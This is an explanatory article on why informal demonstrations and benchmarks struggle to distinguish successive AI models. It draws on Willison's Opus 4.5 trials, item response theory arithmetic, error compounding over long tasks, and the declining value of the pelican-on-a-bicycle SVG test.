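# Telling successive AI models apart when simple demonstrations no longer show a difference

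## A new model that familiar tests cannot tell from the old one

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including working computer code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their competitors release new ones every few months, and users have to decide whether the latest is better than the one they already have. They usually give the new model a small job that the previous one could not do. This worked well when models failed at many small jobs, but it works less well now that the leading models can do most of what a person can set and check in ten minutes. The published tests that developers report with each release have developed a related problem.

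In November 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who co-created the web framework Django and blogs about new models, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for a weekend. He used it to restructure large parts of sqlite-utils, his open-source database tool, working in Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model edit files and run commands. He reported in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) that the model did most of the work across 20 commits (saved sets of changes) and 39 files, adding 2,022 lines and deleting 1,173. His access ended on Sunday evening with a few items unfinished. He switched back to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months before, and kept working at the same pace.

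Willison could not say with confidence that his tasks had identified a meaningful difference, though he did not deny that Opus 4.5 was an improvement. He contrasted it with an image generator that Google had just released, which could draw usable infographics when earlier ones had been laughably bad at them. He no longer had a task like that for language models. He used to keep a collection of problems just beyond the best models, but the models had solved them one by one and he had not replaced them. He wished that developers would publish prompts on which Sonnet 4.5 failed and Opus 4.5 succeeded, and wrote that until then he would keep asking models to draw pelicans riding bicycles.

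In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, Martin Alderson, another developer with a blog, recalls that he also noticed "absolutely no difference" between the two models at first. After more use, he found he could leave Opus 4.5 alone for an hour or longer on work where he would have had to supervise Sonnet 4.5.

### The same models, six weeks later

On 4 January 2026 Willison called the previous November's models an "inflection point". He now thought small improvements had tipped them across an "invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly handle much harder coding problems. He named Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The November date is loose, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, the date of Willison's own post *GPT-5.2* (2025), and his later accounts name GPT-5.1 instead.

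Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, changed his opinion even more. In October 2025 he said of agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) that "they just don't work". Three months later he wrote that in November he had done about 80 percent of his coding by hand and left 20 percent to agents, and that in December the proportions had swapped (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*). By late February, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He gave the example of a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes, which he estimated would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

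Max Woolf, a data scientist, had been sceptical of agents and had found Sonnet 4.5 no help in his work. He then asked Opus 4.5 to write a script to collect data on up to 20,000 videos from a YouTube channel, and the script worked the first time (Woolf, 2026). He moved on to programs in Rust, a language earlier models had always handled badly for him, and those worked too. He judged Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than coding models from just months before, and complained that nobody could say so in public without sounding like a promoter.

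Willison's account kept changing. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), a talk from May, he acknowledged that the change "took a little while" to become clear. On the first anniversary of Opus 4.5's release, he wrote in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that it was the first model whose default result in Claude Code was generally right. He recalled that he had not used Claude Code every day before then because he had to correct it too often. That is hard to reconcile with the Sunday evening when his work continued at the same speed with Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 note is better evidence of what he observed, since he wrote it within a day. The anniversary post reflects a year of use, but also a year of hearing other people describe November as a turning point. In the same post he was undecided again, about whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a new inflection point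 or "just another incremental improvement".

### What it takes to tell two models apart

A new *generation* is a model released as the successor to an earlier one, usually by the same developer. Names don't reliably show which earlier model it succeeds. Opus 4.5 follows Opus 4.1 by number, but Willison compared it with Sonnet 4.5, which was widely considered the best model available at the start of that November.

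A *demonstration task* is a single informal prompt or small project used to show what a model can do. The writer Ethan Mollick took one from a Stanisław Lem story, asking models for a six-line rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word begins with S. *Change blindness* (2024), a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, includes GPT-3's attempt, which broke the rules and made no sense, and reports that Claude 3.5 was the only model to succeed. A test *discriminates* when it gives reliably different results for models that differ in ability, and the poem seems to have done so for a while. A *benchmark* is a formal test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, run on many models. SWE-bench Verified, a much-cited coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, and a model passes an item if its code changes satisfy the project's tests.

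A test can't distinguish between models if they all pass or all fail. Two current models will both sort a list of names correctly, so that task is at the *ceiling*. Woolf's Rust prompts were at the *floor* for years. Each new model he asked for a program that draws word clouds gave him something half-finished. Scores on a whole benchmark can also bunch together. On the strictest measure in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, the top four runs score between 14.29 and 16.33 percent, a spread of four checkpoints out of 196.

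Chance also makes the models harder to tell apart. A model writes its answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one try and a broken one on the next. Suppose the new model succeeds at a task 70 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. Someone who tries each model once will see no difference half the time, and 15 percent of the time will see the old model succeed and the new one fail.

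A difference in results can also come from *contamination*, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, rather than from ability. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to January 2025 and Opus 4.5's up to March 2025. If somebody posted a programming puzzle with its solution in February 2025, Opus 4.5, the newer model, might reproduce the solution from its training data, while Sonnet 4.5 would have to work it out.

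A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task step by step. Claude Code is one. Changing the scaffold can matter more than changing the model. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, and Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the scores. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model at 33.33 percent with a general-purpose scaffold and 42.22 percent with one built for the benchmark, while its page for *Claude Code* lists the same model at 77.78 percent. The team checked the Claude Code set-up for three days, fixed a few grading errors and announced the outcome in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

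### A better model or better circumstances

Two explanations fit the reversal of opinion over that winter. Opus 4.5 may have been better all along in ways that a weekend of ordinary programming could not reveal. Or the model may have changed rather little while the tools, the users' habits, and the mood among programmers who read one another's posts all changed.

Some arithmetic shows how the first could happen. Suppose, as a simplification, that a task is a chain of steps, that a single error spoils it, and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish a five-step task 90 percent of the time, and a model at 99 percent will finish it 95 percent of the time, a difference few users would notice. Over 100 steps, the first model will succeed 13 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. If this explanation is right, Opus 4.5 should beat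 Sonnet 4.5 when both have the same scaffold and instructions, and its lead should grow as tasks get longer. A developer who put Sonnet 4.5 back into the new set-up should soon have to interrupt it again.

If circumstances caused most of the perceived improvement, Sonnet 4.5 should perform nearly as well as Opus 4.5 with the same scaffold, the same instructions and an equally practised user. Enthusiasm should follow holidays and online discussion more closely than release dates, and people who had used agents steadily all year should have noticed little change.

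Some of them noticed little change. On the forum Hacker News, where orange_puff asked *What explains the recent surge in LLM coding capabilities?*, one user of AI coding tools since 2024 saw "no sudden huge jump" and attributed the perceived surge to a marketing campaign over the holidays. Another described predictable growth that had become good enough for people to notice. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, an early review, called the reaction to that model "remarkably muted" and attributed it to "new model fatigue", yet within weeks Willison was naming GPT-5.2 as half of a turning point. In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler, who writes on software design, credits the shift to Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness together, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try them. Willison admits that he became over-excited during that break and has since retired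 quite a few of the projects he began.

Woolf's testimony is weaker than it first looks because he changed several things at once. Before his first real trial of Opus 4.5, he wrote a file of standing instructions for the agent and read up on how to prompt one. After his first tests, he moved from GitHub Copilot to Claude Code. His Rust prompts had also changed from one-line requests to long lists of requirements. He suspects the instruction file may explain why some people get good results and others don't, but he describes no trial of Sonnet 4.5 with the same file. The number of similar stories doesn't settle much either. Willison's collection of posts tagged "november-2025-inflection" includes the essayist Paul Ford and the theatre-software developer Chris Ashworth, who were both struck by the same change, but a collection under that tag will mostly include people who noticed one.

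The comparisons that hold more things fixed suggest a real difference between the models. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.22 percent on CORE-Bench Hard and Opus 4.5 scored 77.78 percent. That is a gap of seven tasks out of 45, so part of it may be due to chance. On SCBench, which makes an agent repeatedly extend its own earlier code, Orlanski reports that Sonnet 4.5 passed the core tests at 35.5 percent of checkpoints and Opus 4.5 at 44.6 percent. There is also some evidence that Claude Code does not improve results. The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long a task a model can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, although one of those scaffolds simply lets the model act, look at the result and act again. The CORE-Bench scores suggest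 that Claude Code did help there, perhaps because the scaffold it replaced suited Opus 4.5 badly.

Neither set of results shows a leap, however. On CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code, Sonnet 4 scored 46.67 percent, Sonnet 4.5 solved seven more tasks, and Opus 4.5 solved another seven. On SCBench, Opus 4.5 gained about nine points, and the next model, Opus 4.6, gained about nine more to reach 53.8 percent. The gain was therefore probably real but ordinary in size, and happened to make agents reliable enough that programmers could stop supervising every move. Many people probably discovered this at the same time because they had two weeks free. Willison gave a similar account in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), describing incremental improvements that made agents reliable enough for daily use once paired with their harnesses.

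His Sunday-evening switch was a better-designed comparison than most of what followed, because only the model changed while the project, the scaffold and the programmer stayed the same. But it covered only a few leftover items, and an expert was there to catch mistakes. Much everyday use has the same limitation. In Anthropic's usage figures, which Latent Space reproduces, the median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, so the model has little opportunity to go wrong.

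### Better, by how much, and at what

People who disagreed about Opus 4.5 were often answering different questions. One was whether it was better than Sonnet 4.5, which can be answered without saying how much better, and nobody quoted here argued that it was worse. Willison complained in November that he could not see the improvement in his own work.

How much better Opus 4.5 was than Sonnet 4.5 depends on the unit. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Tops Coding Benchmarks, Beats GPT-5.1* (2025). The difference is 3.7 percentage points, which is about 5 percent more successes or about 16 percent fewer failures. Woolf's "order of magnitude" has no unit. Alderson used running time, guessing by feel that an agent could now run five times as long before failing.

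The third question is what a model is better at, and two models can rank differently on different tasks. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro trailed Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 76.2 percent to 77.2, but led 54.2 to 42.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Gemini 3 Pro impressed Alderson with the look of the web pages it designed, which neither benchmark measures.

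## How a task's difficulty decides what it can reveal

Whether a task can separate two models depends mostly on how hard it is for them. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, turns that dependence into a formula. It takes the record of who answered which exam question correctly, and estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the examinees together. Researchers now use it with language models as the examinees. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted one of its standard forms to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. In that form, the probability p that a model succeeds at a task is

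p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. The task's discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by about 2.7.

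The curve is S-shaped, flat near 0 and 100 percent and steep in between, so steady improvement looks like a slowdown near 100 percent if you watch only the success rate. A gain of 2.2 units takes a model from 50 to 90 percent, but it needs another 2.4 units to reach 99 percent and 2.3 more to reach 99.9 percent. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) fits a logistic curve to workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. It projects success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030, but near-perfect rates only around 2035.

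### What one trial is worth

The *information* that one trial carries about a model's ability is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The slope, a·p(1−p), is how fast the success rate p rises with ability, and the variance, p(1−p), measures the luck in one result. The information is therefore a²p(1−p). Near the ceiling, the lower variance helps, but the slope shrinks just as fast and is squared, so the information falls.

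With a = 1, the information peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time. At a 99 percent success rate it is 0.0099, so an evaluator needs about 25 trials to learn as much as from one trial at a 50 percent success rate. The information approaches zero as the success rate nears 0 or 100 percent.

No single task is the best test for every model. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model's ability rising through 50 stages of training and calculated which questions in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, carried the most information at each stage. These were very easy questions at the start and very hard ones at the end. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that a large fraction of benchmark questions carry almost no information, and that the problem is worst for the weakest and strongest models. Part of this problem comes from treating each difficulty estimate as exact, and that part largely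 disappears when the calculation allows for error in the estimates.

### Two models, two units apart

Suppose the newer of two models is 2 units more able than the older one, and that a = 1. On a task midway between them, the older model succeeds 27 percent of the time and the newer one 73 percent. An evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 percent risk of announcing one where none exists. The number of trials each model needs is approximately

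n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 is the constant for those two risks. The answer is about 15 trials each.

On a task 3 units below the older model's ability, the success rates are 95.3 and 99.3 percent. The evaluator needs about 245 trials of each model to tell them apart, even though the gap in ability between them is the same as before.

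Most people who try out a new model run one trial. If each model attempts the easy task once, both will succeed 95 percent of the time. If an unlabelled answer is equally likely to have come from either model, a correct answer to the easy task raises the probability that the newer model wrote it from 50 to 51 percent. A correct answer to the midway task would raise it to 73 percent. A wrong answer to the easy task would be good evidence for the older model, which is seven times as likely to produce one, but fewer than 3 answers in 100 will be wrong.

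The same formula applies to safety tests, where the best models rarely fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1 percent to 0.5 percent takes about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, would detect that drop 23 percent of the time.

The 15 trials should also be 15 different tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task in METR's data on software tasks. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60 percent of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Models tend to have particular tasks that they nearly always or nearly never solve, so rerunning one prompt 15 times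 mostly measures how a model does on that prompt.

### Faster progress, smaller steps

A task is useful for comparing successive models while their success rates on it lie between, say, 10 and 90 percent. With a = 1, that range covers 4.4 units of ability. The number of years the task stays useful is therefore 4.4 divided by the units of ability that models gain per year, so it halves if progress doubles in speed.

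*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates, from a mix of developers' own figures and independent ones, that the odds of solving a problem in SWE-bench Verified multiplied by about 5.8 each year between October 2024 and July 2026. If the benchmark is treated as one large task, that is a rise of 1.76 log-odds units a year, and the success rate would take roughly two and a half years to go from 10 to 90 percent. A single prompt can stop distinguishing models much sooner, because it has only one level of difficulty, while a benchmark's problems cover many. In robotics, even whole benchmarks that were hard at release lasted only 7 to 21 months, according to *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), which counts a benchmark as finished when the best system is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90 percent of the tasks.

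Frequent releases cause a separate problem. If a developer divides a year's progress among six models instead of putting it all into one, each model is only a sixth as far ahead of its predecessor. On a task midway between the two models, the number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap six times smaller takes over 36 times as many. On a task 3 units below the older model the number grows less steeply, about 16-fold, but from a much higher starting point. At the SWE-bench Verified rate, and with a = 1, the formula gives these figures:

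| Time between the two models | Gap in ability | Trials each, task midway between them | Trials each, task 3 units below the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.76 | 19 | 280 |
| Six months | 0.88 | 80 | 690 |
| Two months | 0.29 | 730 | 4,600 |

Two months is a realistic interval between successive models. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months after GPT-5.2, the previous leader on METR's measure. Running a whole benchmark helps, since each run contains many trials, but small improvements still take repeated runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an evaluator needs 9 complete runs per agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2 percent improvement. Detecting an improvement half that size would take about four times as many runs.

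A user who compares each release with the previous one may see no difference six times in a row and still end the year with a much better model. Comparing the latest model with one from a year earlier would show the improvement in about 20 well-chosen tasks.

### Where the difference goes

Small differences in error rate per step become large differences in success over long tasks, as they did for the models that got 98 and 99 percent of steps right. The effect is more extreme when both models make fewer errors. If one model succeeds at 99 percent of steps and another at 99.9 percent, both will almost always pass a one-step demonstration. On a 100-step job that any error would ruin, their success rates are 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 percent. The longer job is harder, so both models fail often enough to tell them apart.

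Testing with long jobs takes about as much effort as testing with one-step trials, however. By the formula above, separating these two models takes about 1,060 one-step trials per model, or about nine 100-step jobs, which contain up to 900 steps. Long jobs are more convenient because each one combines 100 nearly certain results into a single uncertain one, which a person can check by seeing whether the final product works.

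In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a job can have before the success rate for the whole job falls to some level s. The number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. For s = 50 percent, a model with a 99 percent success rate per step can manage 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent can manage 693.

Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named words for the models to look up and add to a running total. Nearly all the models, apart from the smallest, got the first addition right almost every time. Yet the best open model in that test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers then let leading models of 2025 reason,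 and measured the longest list each could add up in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A demonstration with three numbers would have shown no difference between them. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up numbers is not real work. A lead on this task may not carry over to programming.

### Errors that depend on one another

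Raising p to the power of the number of steps assumes that every step has the same error rate, that an error at one step doesn't affect the next, and that the model never recovers from an error. Each of these assumptions is wrong to some extent for real models.

Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that models without reasoning then made more mistakes of their own, while Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not. Errors also cluster at particular steps. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long logic puzzles, found that error rates were near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. The hard steps differed between models, so a single long puzzle may favour one model by accident.

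Results on whole tasks can't settle how the risk of failure changes during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk per minute of human working time explained METR's data well. Ord withdrew this in a February 2026 note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher's analysis suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then proved that the risk could appear to fall even if it were constant within every task, as long as some tasks were riskier than others. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models and found that they did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long. The success rate on a one-step test may therefore be higher than the success rate on the same step within a long task.

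The ability to notice and repair mistakes makes the most difference on long tasks. Suppose two models both make mistakes on 1 percent of steps, but one catches and fixes nine in ten of them before they do harm. Its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, so it finishes about 90 percent of 100-step jobs, while the other finishes about 37 percent. A one-step demonstration can't show this difference, because the models are equally good at single steps and there is rarely a mistake to repair.

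Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, consider a version in which errors do their damage gradually. Each step has a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and an unrepaired error has a 5 percent chance per step of ruining the job. With no repairs, about 10 percent of jobs survive 100 steps. If the model has a 25 percent chance per step of repairing the error, about 60 percent do. These numbers are illustrative, and measured repair rates can be low. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19 percent of its erroneous steps on tests of tool use. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate them, and found that 72 percent contained evidence of the error before the failure. In most of those, no agent acted on it. Because they looked only at failures, their sample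 leaves out runs in which an agent did repair its mistake.

A scaffold can correct the errors instead. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had relatively small models solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves. Their system sampled each move repeatedly and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p each time, and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ). At 99 percent accuracy and a lead of four votes, that leaves about one wrong move in 96 million. The method fails on the hard steps that *LEAD* describes, where the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Where it works, it can let a weaker model finish a task that a stronger one fails without it.

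### Difficult for whom

It is hard to choose a task of the right difficulty, because people judge by what would be hard for them. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. It compared these estimates with human measures, such as school grade and expert ratings, and with simple indicators, such as answer length, and found mostly weak correlations. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and difficulty estimated with item response theory. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that questions that are hard for people are often trivial for models.

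Nguyen and Fithian report that on METR's 228 software tasks, the time a human professional needs predicts difficulty for models well over the whole range, but hardly at all for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Replacing a task that takes a person five minutes with one that takes twenty may therefore not make a demonstration any harder for the model. It is safer to judge difficulty by how often current models fail.

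The curve also gives each model a single number for ability. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, this ranks the models in the same order on every task, with the higher-numbered model always more likely to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro does not fit this well, since it was far ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on Terminal-Bench but slightly behind it on SWE-bench Verified. Still, a single number can capture much of the difference between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Other analyses, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, include one with three separable abilities and one with a general factor that explains 65.6 percent. Hofmann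 and colleagues got worse results when they gave each model several abilities than when they gave it one per benchmark.

Those percentages come from collections that mix weak and strong models. Two successive leading models will be close in general ability, so their particular strengths should account for more of the difference between them. A user who wants to know which is better at database work will learn more from database tasks than from an average across tasks.

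The formula a²p(1−p) applies only to passes and failures. Two correct solutions can differ in how directly the model reached them, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences predict ability. A language model compared pairs of transcripts in which two models had solved the same problem, and these comparisons were used to predict how well newer models would do on harder problems. The squared error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that used only the scores. That baseline was weak. Because every answer was correct, it could only predict that each new model would be as good as the average earlier one. The method also failed when models changed how they worked. With late-2024 models as its reference, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

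## Why a well-known demonstration stops tracking ability

The best-known demonstration task for language models is drawing a pelican riding a bicycle. In October 2024, Willison first sent the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), he says he chose it because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that the models' training data contained no such drawings. He has tried the prompt on almost every major release since, and Hacker News readers ask for the drawing when he is late. For about a year, better models drew better pelicans. In 2026, the drawings stopped being a reliable guide to a model's ability, though the leading models could still get them wrong.

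### A drawing written as code

SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format for pictures. A file lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours, and a web browser draws them. Willison (simonw, 2025) saved one model's answer on the code-sharing site GitHub. It starts with a sky-blue rectangle 800 units wide and 600 high, and a green strip of ground along the bottom. The bicycle frame begins as a line through the points (200, 350), (300, 300), (400, 300) and (450, 350). The second number in each pair is the distance from the top of the picture, so the line rises, runs level and falls again, and on its own looks more like a roof than a bicycle.

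A model that produces only text can therefore draw, but it can't see the result. It has to make the frame end at the centres of the wheels, put the feet where the pedals are, and keep all the numbers consistent over many lines of code. In the first batch, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the bird's body. A year later, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison still found the best models' attempts "laughably awful" and reported that few models could get even the bicycle's shape right.

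He meant the test as a joke about how hard it is to compare models. In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he counted 30 significant releases in six months and asked how anyone could tell which were good. The quality of the drawings turned out to match his impression of the models' general usefulness surprisingly well.

There are plausible reasons why the drawings tracked general ability. A model that starts using numbers inconsistently halfway through a drawing will probably do the same with variables halfway through a program. Drawing in code also seems to rely on some of the same internal processes as other skills. Anthropic researchers, whom Willison quotes in his posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle", found a feature (a pattern of activity inside a model) that responds to eyes in faces made of typed characters, in SVG code and in prose. Nobody had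 much reason to train a model for such an odd request, so differences between the drawings probably came from differences in general training.

### A laptop model draws the better pelican

On 16 April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Willison ran a compressed, 20.9 GB version of the Qwen model on his MacBook and described the results in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026). Qwen drew a correctly shaped bicycle frame. Opus got the frame wrong, then got it wrong in a different way when he tried again at its highest reasoning setting.

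The result gave Willison "a little glint of suspicion", so he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly because of a comment in its code about the flamingo's sunglasses. He concluded that Alibaba had probably not trained Qwen for his test, and that the drawings had lost even their loose connection with a model's usefulness, because he very much doubted that Qwen's 21 GB model was more powerful or useful than Opus 4.7.

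Five drawings are not much evidence, especially when the judge knows which model made each one and gives credit for charm. But Opus twice drew a misshapen frame, which is an error whatever the judge's taste. Similar results followed, and by July GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was drawing better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Willison called the connection "mostly severed" in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). An early sign had come in November 2025, when Willison thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of that month's leading models, but most practitioners preferred Opus 4.5 for their work.

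Opus 4.7 failed at part of the task, so the task had not simply become too easy. Success had become less strongly linked to ability, which the formula for success rates represents as a lower discrimination a, and making the drawing harder would not fix that.

Comparisons within one developer's family of models have held up better. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol did at any setting, according to a post in Willison's feed *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*. Mistral Large 3 drew a terrible pelican and scored 9 on the combined index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Its successor drew a good one and scored 38. Smaller improvements are harder to see. Willison found GPT-6.1 Sol's pelicans "not notably different" from those of the GPT-6 family. He also tried 21 compressed versions of IBM's small Granite 4.1 3B, from 1.2 to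 6.34 GB, and found them all "pretty terrible", with no relation between size and quality.

The reasoning setting can change a drawing as much as the choice of model does. At its lowest setting, Claude Fable 5.1 drew a plain pelican using 1,998 tokens (pieces of text), which cost 10 cents. At its highest, it used 65,927 tokens, which cost $3.30, and drew the best pelican Willison had then seen from an Anthropic model. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting twice reached its 128,000-token limit without finishing a drawing. Comparing two models at their default settings may therefore mostly show how long each one reasons.

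### Three ways to break the link

A lab could have trained its model on the exact prompt, which would make the model's pelican on a bicycle better than its other drawings. The labs know about the test, and their models can recognize it. Claude Haiku 5.5 began its reasoning by calling the request "the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". That doesn't show deliberate training, because two years of public posts about pelicans will have entered ordinary training data. Such exposure also might not improve the drawings. Many of those Willison has published are bad, and he approvingly links to a collection by Steve Cosman that deliberately mislabels its pictures, including a bear on a snowboard presented as a pelican on a bicycle.

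A lab could also have trained its model on SVG drawing in general, which would improve flamingos and frogs as much as pelicans. Google probably did. It advertised better SVG animation when it announced Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, as Willison reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, posted a video that included a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. In October, Willison wrote that Google was the only lab where he knew staff had invested specifically in SVG. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written the previous November that "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that OpenAI did not repeatedly adjust its models to improve such drawings.

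Training a model on the whole skill of drawing is legitimate, because the model really does draw better. But a good drawing is then weaker evidence of the model's other abilities than it was before models were trained to draw.

The link can also weaken without special training, because the best models now differ in abilities that drawing doesn't require. Willison thinks the most important ability in current models is operating tools reliably as a conversation grows longer, but his prompt involves only a single reply and no tools.

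Narrowing the range of models also weakens a correlation by itself. Suppose that drawing and general ability correlate at r = 0.8 across all models, and that someone then compares only the leading models, whose abilities are spread a third as widely (u = 1/3). If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation among those models is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

or about 0.41. The drawings would seem to have stopped following ability among the leaders even though nothing about the models' drawing had changed, and they would still separate Mistral Large 3 from Mistral Large 4. This can't fully explain the result from April, however, if Willison is right that the laptop model was much weaker than Opus 4.7. Either Qwen had more training in drawing, or drawing needs less general ability than it used to. The flamingo counts a little against training on the exact prompt but can't decide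 between those two explanations.

### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In July 2026 the blogger Dylan Castillo tested whether labs had trained for Willison's famous prompt. For *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026), he combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts in nearly the same words as Willison's. Seven models drew each one three times: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. Castillo repeated a request whenever a drawing failed to render, which happened only 11 times for the 1,008 images.

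Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each image from 1 to 5, and the image's score was the average of the three ratings. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles. Bicycles scored almost the same as planes, which did badly partly because models often took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

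A low rank doesn't rule out special training, because the combination may simply be hard. Luna found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. Castillo therefore fitted a regression, which in words is

score = lab + combination + pelican boost + bicycle boost + pelican-on-bicycle boost

The lab term measures how well a lab's model draws overall, and the combination term measures how hard each of the 48 pairings is for the seven models together. The regression estimates the three boosts separately for each lab. The first two measure how much better the lab's model does than the average lab's on pelicans and on bicycles. The third measures how much better it does than the average lab's on the famous pairing, beyond what the first two predict.

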